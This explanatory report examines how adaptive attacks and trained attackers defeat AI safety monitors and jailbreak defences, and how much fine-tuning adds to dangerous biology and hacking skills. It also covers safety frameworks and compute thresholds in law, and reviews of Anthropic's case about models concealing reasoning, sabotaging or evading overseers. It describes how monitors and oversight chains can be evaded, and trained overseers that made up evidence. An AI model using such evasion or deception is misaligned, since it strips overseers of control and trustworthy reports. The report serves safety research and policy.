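An attacker can search for cases that a monitor's training data missed. By October 2025, researchers had used adaptive attacks to defeat many published defences. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Expert red-teamers working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of its system, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

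A company can respond by retraining its monitor on newly discovered attacks, much as OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to make its models more resistant. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) retrained the guarded models themselves so that their activations stayed the same whether or not a request was disguised. When they trained new attackers against the retrained models, jailbreak success fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero on three of five models.

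Their results also show how misleading fixed tests can be. On one model, a set of standard prompt injections succeeded 4% of the time against the rival defence and 30% of the time against the new method. Attackers trained against each defence succeeded 57% of the time against the rival and 37% of the time against the new method.

Another reply is to use several monitors. If two monitors each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, but a second monitor that misses the same attacks as the first adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. Operators also need to decide when to follow a light check with a stronger one that uses more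 resources. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that, if the light check's scores are well calibrated, the best policy is to accept its verdict when the score is very high or very low and run the stronger check in between. Under this policy, an attack that the light check confidently scores as harmless never reaches the stronger one.

A company can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker who gets past a monitor 5% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through unflagged in 20 independent tries. If the company closes an account after its third flag, that chance falls to 14% per account. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests has less than a 1-in-6,000 chance of reaching three flags. Closing accounts at the first flag would be stricter, but about ten of every eleven flagged requests in the base-rate example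 are harmless.

In practice, however, false alarms aren't spread evenly. The Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a security professional who asked 100 of them could expect about seven flags. A strict limit would shut out some of the people the company most wants to help, and a determined attacker could get around it by opening new accounts.

### One success against full coverage

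An attacker's main advantage is needing to find only one gap. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated red-teamer's successful attacks on Beam. At the 5% setting, the probe reduced the estimated rate of unflagged successes from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one successful attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test. The red-teamer had attacked Beam without feedback from the probe, and one that could practise against the probe would probably get more attacks past it.

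How much a single gap in a monitor's coverage matters depends on the harm. A prompt injection may succeed with one hijacked action, whereas someone planning a weapon probably needs many detailed answers, and the monitor has a chance to catch each one. Anthropic's red-teaming therefore counted how many of eight questions an attack could get the model to answer. The extra chances help less against a universal jailbreak, which by definition works on most of the questions.

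The defender can choose what the monitor trains on and when to change it. The defender also sees attempts from every user, so one attacker's discovery can become training data that protects against the next. An attacker whose request fails may not know whether a probe, a classifier or the model itself stopped it, and the defender can log a flag for later review without blocking anything. The attacker then has much less to learn from than Wang and colleagues had when they trained against KataGo.

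This secrecy is only partial. Attackers learn from each blocked request that the attempt failed, and after enough of them they can work out roughly where the threshold lies. Open guard models offer no secrecy unless their operators modify them, because anyone can download a copy and test attacks on it privately. If a company uses one unchanged, attackers can practice against a fixed copy of it, the same condition that made it possible to train the Go adversary.

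## Laboratories' tests of how much fine-tuning adds to dangerous skills

A company building a monitor wants narrow training to add as much skill as possible, but a company about to publish a model's weights hopes it adds as little as possible, because anyone can train a downloaded model further and the company can't take it back. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. The results are the strongest evidence so far that narrow training may add little.

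### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss as a well-resourced attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing requests, another to do well at biology with a web browser, and a third on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

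OpenAI tested whether any version of gpt-oss reached the level it calls "High". In biology, a High model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had already judged that o3 fell below this level, so a tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 should fall below it too. This is a margin argument, but it compares the models on tests related to the dangerous skill rather than on general capability, so it would still detect a model that has the skill but a low general score.

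Fine-tuning changed the biology scores a great deal. The released model scored zero on a set of long written questions because it refused to answer them, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The tuned version stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of its training data targeted that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

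Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its using the browser. Much of the large gain over the released model is therefore not specialisation gain.

In cybersecurity, there were no refusals for training to remove, and it improved scores very little. The tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 still did better. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. The team estimates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be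 practical for someone searching public code in private, but not for someone trying to avoid detection on a live system.

Most of the failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. This supports the strong reading of the margin argument, in which general capability limits what narrow training can achieve.

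The team also compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The tuned gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology, but on most tests at least one of the other models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The other models didn't get the same training, which would probably have raised their scores too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the tuned versions didn't reach High in either domain, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

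In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied only the effect of removing refusals, using Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it was willing to answer. After they removed the refusals, this product rose with model size, as expected from the margin argument. The product overstates the abilities of the weakest models, because a model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 25% by guessing among four options.

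### One laboratory, one budget, two domains

OpenAI was testing its own model, gpt-oss, which it wanted to release, although its researchers chose methods that should have made the model look more dangerous. They tried only one level of spending, so their results don't show how much a richer attacker would gain. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

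The paper lists several limitations. The training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked alone with basic tools, whereas other researchers have had better results by dividing the work among several agents. Further pre-training could also have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in the original pre-training, but this may not have mattered much, since gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

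The small cybersecurity gain also contrasts with the result for the attackers that Wen and colleagues trained, whose success rate against GPT-4o rose from 0% to 98%. The difference may come from what the starting model had already learned. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively on reasoning and tool use before the experiment, so training on 264 more puzzles added little. Developers don't normally train their models to hijack other models, so that skill had much more room to improve. If this is right, the gpt-oss result is a good guide to how much fine-tuning adds to skills that developers already train for, but it probably understates the gain for skills they neglect.

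### Measuring a cheap improvement in training compute

Studies of older models found much larger gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a language model after pre-training, the expensive first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra pre-training would have had the same effect.

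Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model pre-trained with an amount of compute $C$, and let $P^*(C)$ be the score of the same model after the improvement. The next step is to find the compute $C'$ at which an unimproved model would do equally well:

$$P(C')=P^*(C),\qquad \text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Google's PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Researchers fine-tuned them on carefully cleaned scientific papers to make Minerva. On two sets of hard mathematics and science problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so fine-tuning helped more than a 67.5-fold increase in compute. On two easier tests, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so fine-tuning helped less than a ninefold increase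 in compute.

The gains from other kinds of fine-tuning were just as uneven.

| Fine-tuning | Cost as a share of pre-training | Largest gain | Where it helped less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 10% | Over 67 on hard problems | Below 9 on two easier tests |
| Use of tools such as a calculator (Toolformer) | About 0.1% | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | No gain in translation |
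| A larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests | Not reported |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | About 0.3% | Over 3,900 at following instructions | No gain on many other language tests |

The review also covered prompting and ways of choosing among several answers. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training.

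These numbers may be unreliable because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the developers of a technique may have picked tests that suited it. A huge gain can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on a particular test. A technique that adds 10 points has a gain of 10 if ten times the compute also adds 10 points, but a gain of 100,000 if ten times the compute adds only 2.

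The models are also old, dating from 2020 to 2023, and many had received little training beyond predicting text. Developers now train nearly all their models to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools, so an attacker starts from a model that already has most of these improvements. On professional hacking challenges, the compute-equivalent gain from tuning gpt-oss was too close to 1 to measure.

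### When the next generalist overtakes the specialist

Even a real gain from fine-tuning may not last. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a specialist model, with the general models that came before and after it. OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming problems so that it could enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the website CodeForces.

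| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, fine-tuning only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy for choosing among programs | 2214 |
| o3, with no contest-specific strategy | 2724 |

Fine-tuning added 134 points, and hand-designed methods for choosing among many candidate programs added another 407. The general-purpose o3 then beat the complete specialist system by 510 points. On the Olympiad problems, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 under contest rules, which was about average among the contestants. In a later test on the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also learned by itself to check its faster program against a slow but simple one, a version of what OpenAI's engineers had built into o1-ioi by hand.

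The case for generalists is strongest here, but o3 also had much more training compute than o1. The comparison shows that a specialist can lose to a next-generation general model, but it doesn't show that tuning o3 for the contest would have been pointless. Later contest systems suggest that specialised methods still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, then grouped and ranked them much as o1-ioi had done. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a return to building a model specifically for the contest, in this case the 2026 Olympiad.

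### Small specialists that find software flaws

Some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can add a lot to a dangerous skill comes from the search for security flaws in software. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether code is vulnerable. It did better than many much larger open and commercial reasoning models on tests in several programming languages, including Java, which was not part of its fine-tuning. As part of an agent that also retrieved related code, it found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. The base model did poorly before fine-tuning, so most of this skill must have come from the fine-tuning.

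Nie and colleagues trained the specialist on the written reasoning of two larger general models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, after discarding reasoning that led to wrong answers. Such a specialist can outperform the models it learned from on one task, but only if someone has built good general models first. The commercial models the paper calls leading, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also far weaker than those of 2026.

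*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialist model with newer general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The specialist ran on a single graphics card and wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe code, while the six general models wrongly flagged between 10% and 50%. When the specialist flagged code, it was right 90.4% of the time, the best result of any model. But neither figure measures how many flaws a model misses, and a model can do well on both by flagging very little.

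In a second test, on five web applications with 118 known flaws, the general models found 4–8% of the flaws, or 10–19% with additional security tools. Specialised agents found more than half of the flaws within individual types of vulnerability, a slightly different measure. Dahiya and colleagues credit the structured testing method built into these agents. A general model could presumably follow the same method, so this part of the advantage may not come from training.

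A small specialist model may also be unable to process enough code. In *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026), the older model GraphCodeBERT scored 61.5% on a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms, but only on excerpts of up to 512 tokens. Finding realistic vulnerabilities often requires far more context.

A test's result can depend more on how much of the task it includes than on which model is tested. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model with unusually strong hacking skills, the security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws. The small models reproduced much of Mythos's analysis. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* calls this kind of capability "jagged" because it doesn't rise smoothly with model size. A reply, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, points out that the small models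 had received hints as well as the right code. Most of them found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one found the flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE, which sells a competing service, acknowledges that it didn't test whether the models could search a whole project. Still, its experiment suggests that a weak model can be useful once a person or another program has narrowed the search.

A much larger open model seems to contradict the gpt-oss result more directly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and said that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 54.4% on a test of building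 working attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Later training can therefore improve cybersecurity skills much more than it did for gpt-oss. But Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a better coding model whose hacking skills had emerged along the way, so its general capability probably rose too, and these scores don't measure the gain from specialisation alone.

### Biological models without a general score

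Some specialized biology models are hard to place on a scale of general capability. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and other models learn from genetic sequences as language models learn from text. These models can't answer ordinary questions, so a general index would leave them out or put them at the bottom.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers attackers who might misuse such models to design viruses. It assumes that an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model on public data, so it argues for testing what the model could do both before and after fine-tuning.

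However, a design model covers only part of what an attacker would need. Someone would still have to plan the work and carry it out in a laboratory, and gpt-oss remained worse than experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory work. General models can help with some of the rest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models, mainly for reading, writing and coding, almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Because the two kinds of system do different jobs, an evaluation of either alone could miss what a person can do with both.

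### How long a lead has to last

If generalists eventually catch up, the harm a specialist can do depends on how long its lead lasts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a useful point of comparison from October 2026. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put GLM-5.3, the best open model, at 160. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, and the best closed models had since reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

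Suppose someone trained GLM-5.3 into a specialist that also scored 171. If the lag stayed the same, an open model without special training would reach that score in six or seven months. If building the specialist took three months, its lead over such models would last only another three or four.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag of four to seven months for two earlier open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag from one model's release to another's, whereas Epoch AI measures it back from October. Measured from its August announcement, GLM-5.3 was only about four or five months behind. AISI found a longer lag on many-step simulated attacks than on short tasks, though it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

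AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. A specialist model would shorten that time. Even a three-month lead can matter, because some attacks need much less time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and nobody had to specialise the model first.

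### Testing the tuned version

AISI notes that its figures probably understate the open models' abilities slightly because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. The gpt-oss study's long biology questions are an extreme case, with the released model scoring zero and the tuned one outperforming experts. Testing a version without refusals would have corrected much of that underestimate with little effort. When narrow training adds real skill, as it did for the prompt-injection attackers, only a test of the tuned model would reveal it.

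Companies differ on whether they test versions of their models trained for specific dangerous tasks. In 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and that there was limited public evidence that it had. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a clear example of such testing, but gpt-oss is an open model. The need is most obvious for open models because outsiders can freely retrain a closed model only if the company sells that service or someone steals the weights.

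One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better tools and agents around it. Adler agreed that this was generally true but said companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't appear to test those either.

A company that doesn't test a fine-tuned version of its model has to guess how much the tuning could add. Davidson and colleagues suggested leaving a safety buffer for later improvements by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The right size of that buffer depends on the skill. A buffer based on the gpt-oss hacking results would be close to zero, while one based on Minerva's hardest problems would have to allow for a 67-fold increase in training compute.

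## Safety frameworks and laws that rely on general capability

In September 2023, Anthropic included a buffer of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk. It measured the buffer in *effective compute*, roughly the training computation a model would have needed to reach the same quality without better training methods. The company would test for dangerous skills each time effective compute grew fourfold. It wanted to detect the danger while a model would still need six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so that no model could become dangerous between tests. It also planned to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

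A year later, in its October 2024 update, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confirm the buffer was there. Its staff hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold margin, and its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That trend gives some reassurance about the next, larger model, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning could add to the present one. The version of the policy released that month called for a new assessment after fourfold growth in effective compute or after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic counted that progress in months because it had no better way to measure it.

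### What the companies' frameworks measure

Most of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describe a dangerous result directly. One is met if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. Another concerns weapons development that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists, and neither threshold depends on a general capability score.

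The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge. A developer whose systems meet this threshold should argue that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", so the framework explicitly allows a capability margin. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add evidence such as monitoring, and assessments showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed.

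General capability matters most in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if progress in "aggregate capabilities" doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. In its example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means about 81-fold growth. An aggregate measure makes sense here because the threat is faster progress overall. But it is slow to detect a model that is good only at research, because the model has to speed up research before its effects appear in other models' scores.

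Anthropic also makes a general judgement when deciding whether to analyse a new public model between its regular risk reports, which it does if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models, the test is whether the risks are significantly greater. A specialised public model with modest overall ability could fail to meet the first test, but it probably wouldn't go unanalysed for long, because the regular reports appear every three to six months and cover all public models.

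The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls for tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. These tests don't measure what training for the task would add, which OpenAI later tested with gpt-oss.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. For misalignment, the criterion is whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. DeepMind places alert thresholds below the critical levels so that a model gets a closer look before it becomes dangerous. These thresholds also provide a safety buffer, but it is measured on the relevant skill rather than on general capability.

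### Compute thresholds in law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for later laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. Legislators, however, relied much more on a general measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Threshold in operations | What it triggers | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluation with adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission can designate models below the line, and developers can contest the presumption above it |
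| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A public report on each new model, incident reports; for developers with revenue over $500 million, also a published safety framework and catastrophic-risk assessments | No power to designate models below the line; a state agency recommends updates each year |
| US executive order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and red-teaming results | The Commerce Secretary could redefine the technical conditions |

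Under the EU Act, the threshold creates only a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can consider benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. These criteria are broader than compute, but most still describe a model's general ability or reach.

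The EU Act and SB 53 also define the models they cover by their generality. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only designs proteins would fall outside these rules however much computation went into it.

The 2023 order set a computation threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, in effect an official admission that a narrow model can be dangerous with far less computation. Training the protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The lower threshold was still crude because it depended on the kind of training data and would have covered harmless protein models as well as dangerous ones.

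Fine-tuning is a larger gap. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually uses far less. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its computation threshold, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using that much computation themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for a narrow task will rarely have duties under either rule.

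### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this safety case, which depends on a capability margin. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

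The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it agreed with Anthropic about sabotage risk partly because of what it called the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4. The models have improved a great deal since then, so that reasoning is now weaker.

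The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence is that the models perform poorly at four skills: reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic had assessed a similar set, including secret keeping, in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Anthropic therefore tested the dangerous skills more or less directly instead of inferring them from a general index, which makes its argument for a safety margin better than most.

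The measurements are still open to doubt. The limitations Anthropic lists for its case include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may change suddenly with scale, and may recognise tests. A model that is good at hiding what it can do might also hide that skill in a test. Mowshowitz adds that many of Anthropic's other claims would fail if the first one did, which Anthropic acknowledges.

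Specialisation could also happen here unintentionally. Training that grades a model on its written reasoning can teach it to leave out whatever lowers its grade. According to Mowshowitz, the report discloses that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of training quite a lot. Such training could make a model better at concealment without raising its general capability score. Evaluators could run a stronger test by training a copy of the model to conceal its reasoning and actions and measuring how well it does so, much as OpenAI did for hacking with gpt-oss. They would still have to decide how much training is enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify.

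### The forecast about red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues have good evidence that general-purpose attackers succeed less often as their targets' lead in capability grows, though this evidence is weakest for the strongest targets. To predict that human red-teamers will stop finding attacks, they also assume that a red-teamer's skill at attacking stays at the level indicated by a general capability score.

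That assumption is wrong for language models, since Wen et al. and Yin et al. both trained small models into effective attackers. People's abilities aren't fixed either, because they practise and can learn from what a trained system discovers, as Pelrine did in Go.

The forecast is still valid as a warning about red-teaming. If ordinary testers find fewer attacks as models get stronger, their failure to find one becomes weaker evidence that none exists. None of the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest worked against GPT-5.6, but a small trained attacker later succeeded against two versions of it.

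A better safety test would use AI attackers trained against the finished model. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. This measures attacking skill directly, but outperforming human testers is a low standard if trained attackers are the main threat. A company can set a higher standard because it can train attackers against its own model as often as it likes, without risking a ban as an outsider would.

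A trained attacker's failure to break a model proves little unless that attacker has succeeded against another model. In tests by Yin and colleagues, two other trained attackers scored zero against the same models that the team's own attacker could break. A company should first show that its attacker can defeat a comparable model. It should also report the number of attempts, because zero successes in 300 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. That bound applies only to the attacker tested.

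### The chain of overseers

Nested oversight depends on more premises:

1. A narrower gap in general capability makes each check more likely to succeed.
2. A model that passes its check will oversee the next one honestly and competently.
3. The strongest model is no better at evading its overseer than its general capability suggests.

The first depends on the task. In Backdoor Code, for example, a more capable overseer was barely better than a weaker one.

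There are reasons to doubt the second as well. Even some of the most capable models did poorly on TASTE, which tests how well they judge safety research, a job a real overseer might have. Honesty is a separate problem, since the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained to catch an imposter also learned to make up evidence.

Specialisation affects the third premise most directly, and the formula from Engels and colleagues gives the size of the effect. In the earlier example, where the strongest model had a 300-point lead in the oversight game, a chain of two checks succeeded 18% of the time. Suppose training then changes the models' skill at this game but not their general ratings. If the strongest model becomes 200 points better at evading its overseer, the chain's success rate falls to 8%. If both overseers gain 200 points instead, it rises to 49%, and if all three models gain 200 points,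 it rises to 30%. A company that looked only at general ratings could not distinguish these four cases.

Small steps still help when the overseer has the advantage in the game. Kirchner and colleagues' results on school mathematics suggest that a trained overseer can be much weaker than the model it supervises.

The right way to repair this argument is to state the margin for each kind of work, as the overseer's measured skill at catching misbehaviour minus the supervised model's measured skill at getting misbehaviour past it. Further training of either model would require measuring both skills again. To measure the supervised model's skill, the company would have to instruct or train a copy of that model to try its hardest to get misbehaviour past the overseer.

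### The exemption below a threshold

Developers usually have no legal duty to test a model that falls below a law's threshold, although no law declares such a model safe. A company that uses a similar threshold in its own planning will also skip tests it considers unnecessary. Skipping them is reasonable only if a model's general capability limits its dangerous skills, and if nobody later improves those skills without also raising the measure of general capability.

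A rough calculation shows how far below the legal lines a capable specialist can be. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

$$C\approx 6\times N\times D$$

Here $C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly $7\times10^{23}$ operations. The EU threshold is 14 times as high, and California's is almost 140 times as high. The kind of attack training that Wen and colleagues gave the model would add well under 1% to its operation count. VulnLLM-R, which specializes in finding software flaws, is about the same size.

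The threshold still has some use despite these examples. OpenAI's training of gpt-oss barely improved its hacking, so for some skills a low general score is a good indication of what fine-tuning could achieve. But someone has to do the fine-tuning to find out which skills those are.

A single test before release is also not enough, because training methods improve. The older frameworks partly addressed this by setting intervals for re-testing. Anthropic counted six months of progress in fine-tuning as a reason to test again, and in the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of such progress. A fixed schedule is easy to follow but has little to do with when better methods appear. Companies could also re-test when researchers publish a method that succeeds where earlier ones failed, as Yin and colleagues' method did against GPT-5.6.

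Re-testing is most useful for hosted models, because the company can respond by retraining the model, adding a monitor or withdrawing access. If a model's weights are public, the company can only warn people about a danger that has already been released. The worst-case test before release therefore matters more for these models, as does a large safety margin for skills that developers haven't already trained intensively.

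### The case for general measures

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. A regulator can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills, and nobody has to agree first on which skills are dangerous. Direct tests for dangerous skills cost much more and cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, so a broad measure may be the only warning of a new kind of harm.

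General measures are also fairly hard to game. A company that wanted a low score on a broad index would have to release a worse product or hide its abilities, and either would be bad for business. A compute threshold is easier to get around, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, as VulnLLM-R did. But a threshold used to decide who must run the expensive tests only needs to catch most of the models that need testing, and the European Commission can correct some of its misses by designating other models.

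Direct tests have also become less able to measure the most capable models. Writing about an unreleased system it calls Model 2, Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research were increasingly hard to measure.

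Evaluators have turned to less direct evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. A broad set of scores can keep rising after any single test has reached its limit.

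Model 2 is a reason not to rely on such a collection alone. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, the general index in Anthropic's report, which is about a month of normal progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's lower score than the older model suggests that the test is noisy, but Model 2's lead over each of them is larger than the 4.5-point gap between them. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and didn't give it a full set of general skills. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access than it had in October, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had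 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
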